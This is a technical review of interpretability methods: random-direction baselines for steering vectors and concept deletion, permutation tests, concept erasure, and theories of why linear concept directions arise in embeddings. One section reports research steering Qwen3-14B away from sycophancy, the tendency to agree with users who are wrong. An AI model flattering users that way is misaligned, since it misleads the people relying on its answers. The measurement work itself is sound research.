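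A steering step of length c in a random direction moves the activation by only about c/√d along the concept direction, where d is the dimension of the activation space. At d = 4,096, that is c/64. If the output depends mainly on the concept direction, a random step has to be about 64 times as long as a step along that direction to have the same effect.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* compared deleting a concept direction with deleting a random one for 17 concepts, such as negation, sarcasm and deception, in 29 language models. It computed each concept's direction as the difference of means between two groups of sentences, made up of about 250 pairs. It then deleted this direction partway through the model and measured how far apart the two groups were at the final layer. It repeated this with ten uniformly random directions for each concept and model.

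Deleting the concept direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. It had a larger effect than deleting any of the ten random directions in each of 472 combinations of concept and model. That count leaves out 21 combinations, mostly in GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, in which deleting the concept direction did not reduce the separation.

The 0.07% is about what geometry predicts, since 1/d ranges from 0.02% to 0.2% across these models. The median ratio between the two effects was about 2,550, but according to the study, this should not be treated as an effect size. The effect of a random direction shrinks roughly as 1/d, so doubling a model's width roughly doubles the ratio even if the concept direction's effect stays the same.

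The concept direction had another advantage over a random one because, by the study's definitions, the same sentence pairs determine both the direction and the separation score. Deleting a difference-of-means direction removes the entire gap between those means in the layer where it was computed, even if the labels are shuffled. A large loss of separation is therefore weak evidence that the labels are meaningful, unless the researcher measures it on held-out pairs.

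### Matching the size of the intervention

Researchers often give random steering vectors the same length as the concept vector. But steps of equal length can change a model's output by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, match the change in output instead. They steer the model on neutral prompts, unrelated to the behaviour under study, and compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its next-token probabilities with and without steering. This divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For small steps along a unit vector v, it is approximately

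κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv,

where F is the Fisher information, the measure of sensitivity that Picozzi also used. If vᵀFv is 100 times smaller for a random direction than for the concept direction, the random step must be ten times as long to reach the same κ. Matching κ therefore makes random directions harder to beat, because each one disturbs the model as much as the concept direction does. The match holds only for the chosen neutral prompts, though, and a long step may push activations far outside their normal range.

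Deleting a unit direction u moves an activation h by |h·u|, a distance the experimenter cannot adjust. If the direction holds 5% of the activation's squared length, deleting it moves the activation by 22% of its length. Deleting a uniformly random direction in 4,096 dimensions moves it by about 1.6%. A principal component or a covariance-matched direction is a fairer comparison, because deleting it moves the activation further than deleting a uniformly random one does.

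A fair comparison also has to change the same number of layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* tested whether its method for choosing layers improved deletion. Deleting directions at all the chosen layers worked better than deleting them at a single comparison layer in 94.5% of comparisons. When the study used as many comparison layers as chosen layers, at similar depths, the chosen layers worked better in 53.3%, which is no better than chance. The first result mostly reflected the number and depth of the layers changed.

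### A test against three kinds of random direction

Luo and colleagues steered Alibaba's language model Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They computed a steering vector as the average difference between activations for paired examples, and added it at one layer. They then measured how much this changed the difference between the two answers' logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) on 128 questions with two possible answers.

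Luo and colleagues compared this vector with 320 random directions of each of three kinds. The first kind were drawn uniformly from all directions, and the second from the span of the top eight principal components of the activations. They made the third kind by giving each offset a random sign and averaging the offsets again. They adjusted the step length for every direction to give a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11.

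They fixed two criteria before seeing the results. The steering vector had to beat all three kinds of direction on the mean effect and on the seventh-smallest of the 128 individual effects, which shows whether steering backfires on some questions. Each comparison needed p < 0.01 after the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The steering vector's mean effect was 4.23.

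| Random directions | 95th percentile of their effects | Larger effect than the steering vector | Corrected p | Standard deviation of cosine with the steering vector | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.34 | 8% |
| Offsets with random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.58 | 25% |

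The vector's mean effect beat the first two baselines but narrowly missed the threshold for the third. The vector failed the second criterion against all three, with corrected p-values between 0.79 and 0.97. The seventh-smallest effect was −1.5, so steering made the model noticeably more sycophantic on at least seven questions. A direction that hardly changed any answer would have done better on this criterion, and Luo and colleagues did not establish how often a useful vector would pass it. They interpret the overall failure as a lack of proof that the effect is specific to this vector, not as evidence that the vector has no effect.

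The cosines in the table show how much harder the second and third baselines are. For uniform directions, the standard deviation of 0.014 matches what we would expect in about 5,000 dimensions. For a random direction among eight components, the cosine with the steering vector would have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.35, if the steering vector lay entirely within their span. The observed 0.34 implies that about 91% of the steering vector's squared length lies within the span.

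### Why random signs leave the direction in place

Suppose each offset consists of a common part of length a along a direction g, plus a part of length b that is perpendicular to g and unrelated across pairs. If we give n offsets random signs and average them:

1. The common parts add up to a·g times the average sign. With n random signs, this average is typically about 1/√n in size, so the common part shrinks to about a/√n.
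2. The specific parts also partly cancel, leaving a vector of length about b/√n.
3. Both parts have shrunk by the same factor, so their ratio is still about a to b.

The averaged vector therefore typically has a cosine of about a/√(a² + b²) with g, either positive or negative. Adding more pairs doesn't reduce this overlap. Luo and colleagues derive a more general version, in which the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

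A = (root mean square of the offsets' components along their average direction) / (root mean square of the offsets' lengths).

For the Qwen3 vector, A was 0.606, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.577. A², the share of the offsets' squared length that lies along their average direction, was 37%. With that share, the simple model above predicts that 22% of draws will have a cosine of at least 0.5, and 25% did. The overlap also appears at other layers and for other behaviours. Across 21 combinations of layer and dataset in two related Qwen models, the standard deviation was between 0.44 and 0.92.

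The null distribution therefore contains much of the effect being tested. All four sign-flipped directions that outperformed the steering vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it. Luo and colleagues note that this doesn't invalidate the p-value. If the order within each pair means nothing, every pattern of signs is equally likely, and the real pattern is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. But the overlap makes the test less able to detect a real effect, and it grows as the offsets agree more closely.

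Matching the KL divergence makes this worse, because rescaling the steps discards the difference in length, which is evidence that the offsets agree. If the offsets in this experiment have similar components along their average, that average is about 0.6 times as long as a typical offset. With random signs and 128 pairs, it would be only about 0.09 times as long. A permutation test on the length of the average would easily have distinguished the two. The steering test only tests whether the direction works better than similar directions at equal strength.

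Flipping the sign of exactly half the offsets would cancel any component that is the same in every pair. Luo and colleagues used this balanced design in later experiments, with eight positive and eight negative signs in each block of 16 offsets. But the real vector has all positive signs, so it isn't one of the balanced patterns, and the usual argument that a permutation test is exact no longer applies.

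### Effects that do not depend on the sign

The uniform directions had a mean effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the steering vector's, even though their cosines with it averaged zero. If reversing a step reversed its effect, this mean would be close to zero, because a random direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. So part of the effect must stay the same when the step is reversed. One possible reason is that any disturbance of this size weakens the model's tendency to agree with the user.

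Luo and colleagues report average effects for directions grouped by their cosine with the steering vector. We can use these averages to estimate how much of the effect reverses with the sign of the cosine and how much doesn't. The part that reverses is half the difference between the effects at positive and negative cosines, and the part that doesn't is the mean of the two.

| Size of the cosine | Effect, positive cosine | Effect, negative cosine | Part that reverses | Part that does not |
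|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.31 | 1.09 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | −0.70 | 2.15 | 1.45 |
| 0.89 | 4.13 | −3.40 | 3.76 | 0.36 |
| 1 (the vector and its exact opposite) | 4.23 | −3.90 | 4.07 | 0.17 |

The part of the effect that reverses when the step is reversed grows roughly in proportion to the cosine, as expected if the component along the steering vector causes it. The other part is largest for directions that have little to do with the vector. This changes how to read one of the paper's more surprising results, that directions with a cosine of only 0.3 had 73% of the full effect. If the reversing part is proportional to the cosine, it would account for about 30 of those 73 percentage points, and the rest would also occur with a step in the opposite direction. This estimate is rough because the groups mix different kinds of random direction, but it suggests that researchers should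 also test the opposite of every random direction.

### Whether the effect is the intended one

Luo and colleagues also tried easier targets to check that the test could be passed. A direction for continuing English text in French passed the complete test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A direction for less toxic text passed only in DeepSeek. None of these results remained significant when the researchers allowed slight departures from the assumption of random signs.

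A steering vector may be mislabelled even if its effect is large and reverses when the vector's sign is flipped. A vector meant to reduce sycophancy could make the model correct false statements or contradict everything. To distinguish these, Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested two models with two ways of scoring answers. In all four combinations, the score improved when the user was wrong, but in three of them it fell when the user was right. Comparing the vector with a random direction could not have shown which of these two related behaviours it changed.

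Qwen looked better than DeepSeek on multiple-choice scores but did worse when people rated free-form answers. In DeepSeek, steering raised the rate of correct facts by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and did not lower it when the user was right. In Qwen, the gain when the user was wrong was only 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Shifts in satellite embeddings

A direction that predicts an attribute well can still be a poor direction to move along. In *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026) studied embeddings from AlphaEarth, a Google model that summarises satellite observations of a place in 64 numbers. They shifted the embeddings of 500 places in the United States to try to make each place wetter, warmer or higher, among other changes. They then found the real place whose embedding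 was nearest to each shifted one and checked whether the target property had changed and the others had stayed the same.

Linear probes trained on all the places predicted the properties well, explaining 84% of the variance for precipitation and 98% for elevation. But shifting an embedding by one standard deviation along a probe direction changed the target property by only 0.007 standard deviations. Shifting it along the local principal component most correlated with the property changed that property by still only 0.073 standard deviations, and also changed other properties substantially. Components computed from places across the whole country were barely better than random directions at producing the intended change.

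Rahman and colleagues attribute the failure to curvature because the direction for a property varies from place to place. The cosine between local and global probe directions was 0.14 for precipitation and 0.36 for elevation, compared with an average absolute cosine of 0.10 between random directions in 64 dimensions. They also offer the simpler explanation that a probe trained on 100 neighbouring places captures local patterns that need not hold elsewhere.

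Two further explanations for the tenfold difference don't require curvature. First, Yao and colleagues showed that a probe's weights can point in a very different direction from the displacement that changes the property. Second, the steps may have differed in length. The principal-component shifts were multiples of the standard deviation of neighbouring embeddings along the chosen direction. If the probe shifts were scaled the same way, they were probably shorter, because probes can rely on directions with little variance. After a very short step, the nearest real embedding may belong to almost the same place. Repeating the test with steps of equal length would show how much of the difference comes from the directions.

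### Which behaviours respond reliably

Steering works much better for some behaviours than for others, and the agreement between offsets predicts part of the difference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 datasets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, Braun averaged the offsets of 250 pairs of answers into a steering vector and tested it on 500 other questions.

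Across the 36 datasets, steering had a larger average effect and moved fewer answers the wrong way when the offsets had higher cosines with the steering vector. It also worked better when the two groups of activations overlapped less along the line through their means. Both relationships were statistically significant. The steering vector is an average that includes each offset being compared with it, but the resulting bias is small because, with 250 pairs, it would give unrelated offsets a cosine of only 0.06.

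Some of the relationship between agreement and effect size may come from step length. Braun added the average offset without rescaling it, and offsets that agree have a longer average. If individual offsets have length 10, their average has a length of about 5.5 when their mean pairwise cosine is 0.3, but only 2.2 when it is 0.05. Datasets with high agreement therefore received larger steps, and Braun found that their individual offsets also tended to be longer. Step length is a less likely explanation for the smaller share of answers that moved the wrong way, because lengthening a small step doesn't usually reverse its effect. Repeating the comparison at equal KL divergence would separate the effect of agreement from that of step length.

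Braun also built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt, with and without instructions or examples. The vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. So a successful intervention doesn't show that a model has exactly one direction for the behaviour.

### Concepts that remain readable after deletion

Deleting the direction that a classifier uses often doesn't stop a new classifier from detecting the concept. The LessWrong post *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding* gives an example from GPT-2, where a linear classifier could tell sentences about men from sentences about women with 95% accuracy. Deleting that classifier's direction hardly changed the model's output, and a newly trained classifier still reached 90% accuracy.

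The post compared this with RLACE, a method that trains a projection and a classifier against each other, so that the projection learns to remove the information the classifier uses. RLACE also removed only one direction, but accuracy fell to about 50%, and the model sometimes wrote "she" where "he" fitted better. The RLACE direction and the earlier one had a cosine similarity of 0.6.

Ravfogel, the RLACE paper's first author, explains in a comment that the direction a classifier finds is generally not the one whose removal hides the concept. If we keep only the direction a gender classifier uses and delete everything else, its accuracy stays the same, because it uses nothing else. But the deleted part may still contain information about gender.

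A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose the class means differ by 4 along the first axis, where each class has a standard deviation of 2, and by 1 along the second axis, where the standard deviation is 0.25. The best linear classifier weights each axis by the difference divided by the variance, which gives weights of 1 and 16. This classifier is 99% accurate and relies almost entirely on the second axis. If we delete the classifier's direction, the first axis remains almost intact, and a new classifier is still 84% accurate.

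Deleting the difference of means, which points along (4, 1), works much better. The two classes then have the same mean, and logistic regression trained on those points can do no better than giving every item the same score. For a classifier that does this, the slope of the logistic loss with respect to the weights is proportional to the difference between the class means, which is zero. Because the loss is convex, zero slope means that no other weights give a lower loss. A non-linear classifier could still tell the classes apart if, for example, one were more spread out than the other.

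On new data, deletion removes more of the gap when the researcher has estimated the difference more accurately. If estimates from two halves of the data have a cosine r, each has a cosine of about √r with the true difference. Deleting either estimate therefore leaves √(1 − r) of the true gap. *Geometric Evolution Maps* found that r averaged 0.97 in seven models but was 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B. By this formula, deletion would leave 17% of the gap in the seven models and 49% in Gemma.

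The study also cites held-out tests that fit this pattern. In GPT-2, deleting the estimated direction reduced a probe's score from 0.995 to 0.64. In Gemma-2-2B, the score was 0.948 before deletion and 0.95 after. Because most of the information is still there in Gemma, we can't conclude that the model doesn't use the concept when deleting a direction has little effect.

### What an intervention adds to held-out accuracy

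A later layer may respond to only some of the directions in which an activation varies. If a direction is perpendicular to all of these, a probe can read it with perfect held-out accuracy, but deleting it will not change the output. The gender classifier's direction in GPT-2 had almost no effect on the output, even though the classifier was 95% accurate. High held-out accuracy shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but we need to see a change in the output to conclude that the model's behaviour depends on that part of the activation.

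This follows only if the experiment measures the output. The 66.3% loss in *Geometric Evolution Maps* is a loss of separation at the final layer, so it shows that the deletion's effect carries through the network, but not that the model writes differently. The satellite study had no later network, so its shifts tested only how real embeddings are arranged. An intervention at a language model's last layer, as in Park and colleagues' test with animals and plants, provides no evidence beyond a geometric measurement.

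The clearest evidence in these experiments comes from comparing steps in opposite directions. Reversing the steering vector in Qwen3-14B changed the effect from 4.23 to −3.90 at the same KL divergence, which neither a probe's accuracy nor a general disturbance would explain. This shows only that the direction affects how readily the model agrees with users. Telling whether it represents a concern for truth or a habit of disagreement requires testing it when the user is right.

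## Where concept directions come from if dimension does not supply them

Random vectors do not produce parallel gender offsets, similar vectors for sibling classes such as mammal and bird, or a steering effect that reverses with the sign of the step. The main alternative is that these regularities come from the training text. Words that share an attribute appear in similar contexts, so training a model to predict words from their contexts favors giving them similar vectors. This explains why female words have something in common, but explaining why "queen" minus "king" should equal "woman" minus "man" requires a further argument.

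### From word counts to a parallelogram

Let P(i) be the probability of word i in a large body of text, and let P(i, j) be the probability that a pair of neighbouring words consists of i and j. The co-occurrence ratio

M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))

is 1 if the two words appear near each other as often as they would in randomly scattered text, and higher if they attract each other. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, propose a model in which each word is a list of binary attributes. Each attribute multiplies the ratio by a factor of its own, whatever the other attributes are.

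Suppose the vocabulary has only four words, all equally common. The ratio for a pair of words is the product of two factors. The royalty factor is 1.6 if the words match on royalty and 0.4 if they don't. The gender factor is 1.2 if they match on gender and 0.8 if they don't. "King" and "queen" match on royalty but not on gender, so their ratio is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28.

| | king | queen | man | woman |
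|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| queen | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| man | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| woman | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

Dividing the "queen" row by the "king" row gives 2/3, 3/2, 2/3 and 3/2. Dividing the "woman" row by the "man" row gives the same four numbers, because the royalty factors cancel. Taking logarithms turns the division into subtraction, so the two rows of differences are also equal, at −0.41, 0.41, −0.41 and 0.41.

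The logarithm of M is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that a common version of word2vec trains the inner products of its vectors to approximate PMI minus a constant. In the example, the PMI of two words is a constant, plus or minus 0.69 for royalty, plus or minus 0.20 for gender. Two-dimensional vectors can reproduce everything but the constant:

- king (0.83, −0.45) and queen (0.83, 0.45);
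- man (−0.83, −0.45) and woman (−0.83, 0.45).

These are the corners of a rectangle. Both gender offsets are (0, 0.90), and the royalty offsets are perpendicular to them. Random vectors in two dimensions have no tendency to be parallel or perpendicular, so high dimension does not produce this rectangle. An attribute that has no effect on a word's surroundings, such as a label assigned by coin toss, multiplies every ratio by 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so such an attribute gets no direction.

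Korchinski and colleagues prove more generally that, with any number of independent attributes, embeddings that reproduce the PMI satisfy every such analogy exactly, however strong or weak each attribute is. If the inner products must reproduce M itself rather than its logarithm, the four words need an extra component for the combination of royalty and gender, and the cosine between the two gender offsets falls from 1 to 0.25. Dropping that component, which has the smallest eigenvalue, makes the offsets parallel again, so adding a dimension can make the analogy worse.

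The test of the model used embeddings built from Wikipedia with a 10,000-word vocabulary and a standard set of 19,544 analogies. Embeddings based on log M performed better than those based on M, and their accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions grew.

Earlier explanations started from a similar observation. They assumed that the ratio of any context word's probability near "king" to its probability near "queen" is the same as the ratio for "man" and "woman". *Analogies Explained* (2019) proves that linear relationships follow in embeddings that factorise PMI, and gives explicit error terms. Its proof treats an analogy as a form of paraphrase, which *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* disputes. Another group of models assumed that word meanings spread evenly in all directions. Korchinski and colleagues object that the PMI matrix would then have equal eigenvalues, whereas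 those measured in real text vary widely.

Real attributes are not independent. "Throne" probably appears more often near "king" than near "queen", but there is no reason to expect an equally large difference between "man" and "woman". Each such word adds a component to one of the two offsets, king − queen or man − woman, that the other lacks. When Korchinski and colleagues multiplied every ratio in their model by random noise, the analogies survived, even with only 15% of the possible words in the vocabulary. Fournier and colleagues also measured parallel components with pair-specific additions in word2vec, where the mean cosine between inflectional offsets was about 0.3.

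### Hierarchies from word distances

Royalty and gender can vary separately, but every bird is an animal. Nava and Wyart, in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the argument to such nested classes. They use a normalised form of the co-occurrence ratio,

M*(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)),

which stays between −2 and 2 and is close to the PMI when the PMI is small. They computed it from English Wikipedia, counting pairs of nouns up to 16 places apart after removing all other words, and giving closer pairs more weight. They then compared it with the number of steps between two words in the WordNet hierarchy. The average fell with distance, following approximately 1.967 × exp(−1.235 × distance), so each further step reduces it by about 70%.

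This decay determines which contrasts account for most of the variation between embeddings. Suppose a hierarchy divides "organism" into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". If we fill a seven-by-seven matrix with values from the fitted curve, its four largest eigenvalues are about 3.5, 2.7, 1.8 and 1.8. The first eigenvector has the same sign for all seven words. The second has opposite signs for plants and animals. The third and fourth separate "flower" from "tree" and "bird" from "fish". The plant-animal contrast has a larger eigenvalue than these narrower ones because each side contains several similar words, and their similarities add up.

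Nava and Wyart prove that the leading contrasts follow this coarse-to-fine order in any full binary tree, provided similarity is positive and decreases with distance. Random vectors would not produce this order.

To test the prediction, they sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words under each of 21 root words, including "organism" and "cognition". For each tree, they compared the top k eigenvectors of the fitted matrix with those of the matrix of inner products between the real embeddings. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and averages k/15 for a random subspace. One shuffled baseline reassigned vectors across the whole vocabulary. The other reassigned them only among the 15 words of a tree, which is a stricter test because it keeps the same vectors and changes only their places in the hierarchy.

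Both the word2vec-style embeddings and the unembeddings of Gemma-2B exceeded both baselines. The Gemma result is more informative because Gemma's unembeddings were not built from M*. The word2vec-style embeddings came directly from the leading eigenvectors of M*, rather than from training word2vec, so that test mainly checks whether the average decay also describes individual trees. The Gemma result also held without whitening, unlike the right angles that Park and colleagues measured. Activations from the middle layers of Gemma and Llama-3.2-1B exceeded the baselines too, but by much less.

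In an appendix, Nava and Wyart applied Park and colleagues' test of parent and child vectors to embeddings that involve no language model. They filled a matrix with values of the fitted curve, took its leading 2,048 eigenvectors as embeddings, and estimated class vectors in the same way, with separate 70% samples for parent and child. The cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector was again close to zero, but not exactly zero. With shuffled parents, it was far from zero.

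Shuffling the parents is as weak a control here as in Park and colleagues' experiment. In a second control, which shuffled the embeddings themselves, the cosines also moved away from zero. The main result still weakens the claim that the right angles reveal a special mechanism for hierarchies, because these embeddings have no such mechanism. But the experiment does not show that text alone supplies the hierarchy, because the distances came from WordNet and only the two numbers in the fitted curve came from Wikipedia. The embeddings also had 2,048 dimensions, so high dimension may have helped make the differences between classes perpendicular to what the classes share.

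Statistics of this kind can also produce curves. Nava and Wyart cite work by Karkada and colleagues in which a continuous attribute, such as the time of year, arranges the months in a circle. The same approach therefore explains some exceptions to the linear representation hypothesis.

### What next-word prediction adds

Word co-occurrence is only a rough description of what a language model learns, because the model predicts each token from the whole text before it. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues analyse a simplified version of this task. Each token corresponds to a different combination of binary concepts. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender.

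Jiang and colleagues first derive linear structure from log-odds matching. Suppose the log-odds of "queen" against "king" equal those of "woman" against "man" in every context that leaves gender open. The offset from "king" to "queen" and the offset from "man" to "woman" then have equal inner products with all those context embeddings, so they can differ only in directions perpendicular to all of them. This argument has the same form as the four-word argument, with contexts in place of neighbouring words. Jointly independent concepts meet the condition, but Jiang and colleagues consider it too strict for real language.

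The second route depends on how training works. Suppose a context has established that the next word is female. A perfect model would give "king" a probability of zero, which would require infinite log-odds, so training can only approach this by making the vectors longer. Let f₁ be the embedding of a context that fixes the gender as female, f₀ the embedding of one that fixes it as male, and Δ an offset from a male word to its female partner. The simplified loss for this pair is exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀). Each step of gradient descent changes the offset by

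step size × [exp(−Δ·f₁) f₁ − exp(Δ·f₀) f₀].

For every pair of words, the change is a positive multiple of f₁ minus a positive multiple of f₀. The offsets for "king" and "queen" and for "man" and "woman" start in unrelated directions, but if f₁ and f₀ stay fixed, the parts added to both offsets approach one common direction. If both offsets start with length 1, perpendicular to each other and to the common direction, and each gains a part of length L in that direction, their cosine is L²/(1 + L²). The cosine is 0.5 at L = 1, 0.9 at L = 3 and 0.99 at L = 10.

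Many other offsets could also bring the loss towards zero. Gradient descent tends to reach one solution among many, which is called its implicit bias. This bias takes effect slowly here, because the exponential terms shrink as the offsets grow, and L increases only roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Partial alignment after a realistic amount of training is therefore compatible with the theory.

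Jiang and colleagues also prove that when the context embeddings are trained at the same time, the offsets between contexts align with those between tokens. This proof assumes that the vectors start out mutually perpendicular. Random starting vectors in high dimension are nearly perpendicular, so dimension can help training without providing the direction itself. All these proofs concern one part of the prediction task in isolation.

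Jiang and colleagues' simulations produced concept directions in as few as three dimensions. They generated random dependencies among three to seven concepts, hid some of the concepts in each example, and trained vectors with as many dimensions as concepts to predict the full combination. The mean cosine between token offsets for the same concept was 0.97 with three concepts and 0.995 with seven. Using fewer dimensions than concepts reduced the alignment only slightly. Removing some combinations from the data reduced alignment more for context embeddings than for token embeddings. With 12 concepts, the mean cosine was 0.90 for tokens but only 0.55 for contexts.

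Given enough dimensions, the simulated models also learned nearly orthogonal directions for different concepts, even when the concepts were related in the data, although the theory had predicted orthogonality only for unrelated concepts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training makes the offsets long while the data keep the inner products between different concepts small. If two offsets have length 10 and an inner product of 1, their cosine is 0.01. So a right angle between two concepts in a trained model is poor evidence that they are independent in the text. The right angle also need not be a by-product of thousands of dimensions, since random vectors in seven dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.38 in absolute value.

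The evidence from a real model, LLaMA-2, is much weaker. The test compared pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two with the offsets between the differing words. The mean cosine was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for non-matching ones. This difference is in the predicted direction but tiny compared with the simulated values.

### The role of a linear output layer

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, attribute linear structure to the architecture instead. A transformer's output layer is linear, and so are some of the operations that carry information between positions. Their main theorem states that any feature read through such a linear step occupies the same subspace in every context. To see why, suppose a readout with weights w gives the same value for every context that expresses "France". The embeddings of those contexts must then have the same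 component along w and can differ only in directions perpendicular to it.

The theorem assumes most of what it is meant to explain, because it counts something as a feature only if a linear readout can recover it exactly. Meaningless labels can meet that condition on a limited set of contexts, as in the earlier coin-toss example. Requiring the readout to work on new contexts would exclude such labels, but the theorem does not explain why a readout would do so.

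An experiment on arithmetic provides better evidence that the readout matters. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a non-linear network in place of the usual linear output layer. The model was about 95% accurate on held-out problems, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. The probe did succeed in some runs, where the model arranged the numbers in a circle. If the output layer had been linear, a sufficiently accurate model could not have shown this gap, because the output layer would itself be a successful linear probe. The result shows that a network can learn a task without making the answer linearly readable, but the experiment did not measure how often that happens in the earlier layers of a language model.

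They also tested whether a class name provides the direction for its class. If so, the activation for "France" should resemble the activations for sentences that describe France without naming it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama-3-8B, the name was more similar to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes in 86% to 98% of attention heads (the components that move information between positions), depending on the dataset. Classifying descriptions of animals by their similarity to six class names was 84% accurate in the best head.

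Guessing among six classes is right 17% of the time, but with 300 descriptions, the best of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads would reach about 24% by luck if errors were independent. An accuracy of 84% is far above that. GPT-2 Small's best score of 25% is only slightly above the 22% or so that the best of its 144 heads would reach by luck.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

Changing the text should not affect a finding that dimension alone produces. If the finding comes from the text instead, the number of dimensions should matter only because the model needs enough of them to represent the attributes.

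| Change | Prediction if dimension is the source | Prediction if the text is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Use very few dimensions | The regularity weakens or disappears | It appears once there is room for the main attributes |
| Keep only the leading components | They have no special relation to the concept | Attributes with strong effects on word surroundings come first |
| Change the corpus but keep the dimension | No change | Directions change with the co-occurrence ratios |
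| Scatter the words of the corpus at random | No change | Most shared directions disappear |

The first two predictions have the most direct support. Korchinski and colleagues found that analogies in Wikipedia embeddings emerge at low dimension, and the simulated offsets of Jiang and colleagues were nearly parallel in three dimensions. Accuracy on analogies rises at first as dimensions are added. In the attribute model, this is not an effect of high-dimensional geometry but happens because each new component makes room for another attribute, starting with those that affect co-occurrence most. The coarse-to-fine order in Gemma's unembeddings is also consistent with concept directions coming from the text, although it concerns hierarchies rather than pairs of words.

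Korchinski and colleagues cite an earlier study that bears on the third prediction but can't separate their model from the geometric explanation, because both predict its result. The study removed from the corpus all the word pairs that exemplify an analogy, such as "king" occurring near "queen", and the analogy persisted. So the gender direction does not depend on male and female partners appearing together. In Korchinski and colleagues' model, this is because a word in a vocabulary of 10,000 has a ratio with every other word, and removing a few of these ratios leaves the rest of the pattern in place.

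A better test would add an attribute to the text. A researcher could choose 100 nouns at random, insert a rare word near them throughout the corpus, and train a new model. Dimension alone would not give those nouns a common direction. If co-occurrence produces concept directions, the nouns should share one, including nouns held out when estimating it. The simulations of Jiang and colleagues come close to this test, because their concepts were arbitrary variables with no meaning outside the data, and the models still learned a direction for each. Merullo and colleagues found a contrast between frequent and infrequent relations within one language model, which also suggests that the directions come from the text, but they did not make a controlled change to the corpus.

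Randomly rearranging the words of a corpus would make every expected co-occurrence ratio equal to 1. The gender offsets of a model trained on that text should then be little more than noise. Nava and Wyart reassign trained vectors to different words without changing the training text, so their shuffles do not test this.

Such an experiment would also need word pairs balanced for frequency, because a language model trained on scattered text can still learn how common each word is. If plurals are usually rarer than singulars, the offsets from singular to plural will share a component that makes the second word less likely, and their mean cosine may be positive. The type of scrambling matters too. Reordering words only within each sentence would leave many words near the same neighbours, so a gender direction in word2vec should largely survive it.

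### Directions as controls on the output

Park and colleagues derive the right angles between directions in a concept hierarchy from the requirement that, for example, a vector for changing "bird" to "fish" should not change the probability that the model mentions an animal. Nava and Wyart reply that the organisation of word embeddings "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it".

The functional and statistical views make the same prediction about parallel offsets in a language model's unembeddings, so measuring the offsets more precisely would not show which view describes them better. Suppose that changing a text from male to female multiplies the odds of "queen" against "king" and of "woman" against "man" by the same factor. A model that predicts this text well has to reproduce both changes, so the two offsets must have the same inner product with the change in the context embedding.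 On the functional view, this is what it means to control gender in the output, while on the statistical view it is a ratio learned from the data.

The views differ on hierarchies. In Park and colleagues' functional theory, exact control requires exact right angles, so any departure from 90 degrees is noise or an imperfect representation. The decay of co-occurrence with distance predicts small departures even without noise. It also predicts the order of the leading components, which the functional theory does not. The order found in Gemma therefore favours the statistical account. The model may still use the geometry, because a direction that arises from word statistics can change the output when researchers move an activation along it.

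Function may matter more when the training data stays the same but the readout changes. The model for division modulo 97 was trained on the usual problems but had a non-linear output layer, and it often learned the answer in a form that no linear probe could read well. Co-occurrence in the data cannot explain that difference by itself. For concepts such as gender, the corresponding experiment would be to train two language models on the same text, one with a linear output layer and one without, and compare their offsets in the layers before the output.
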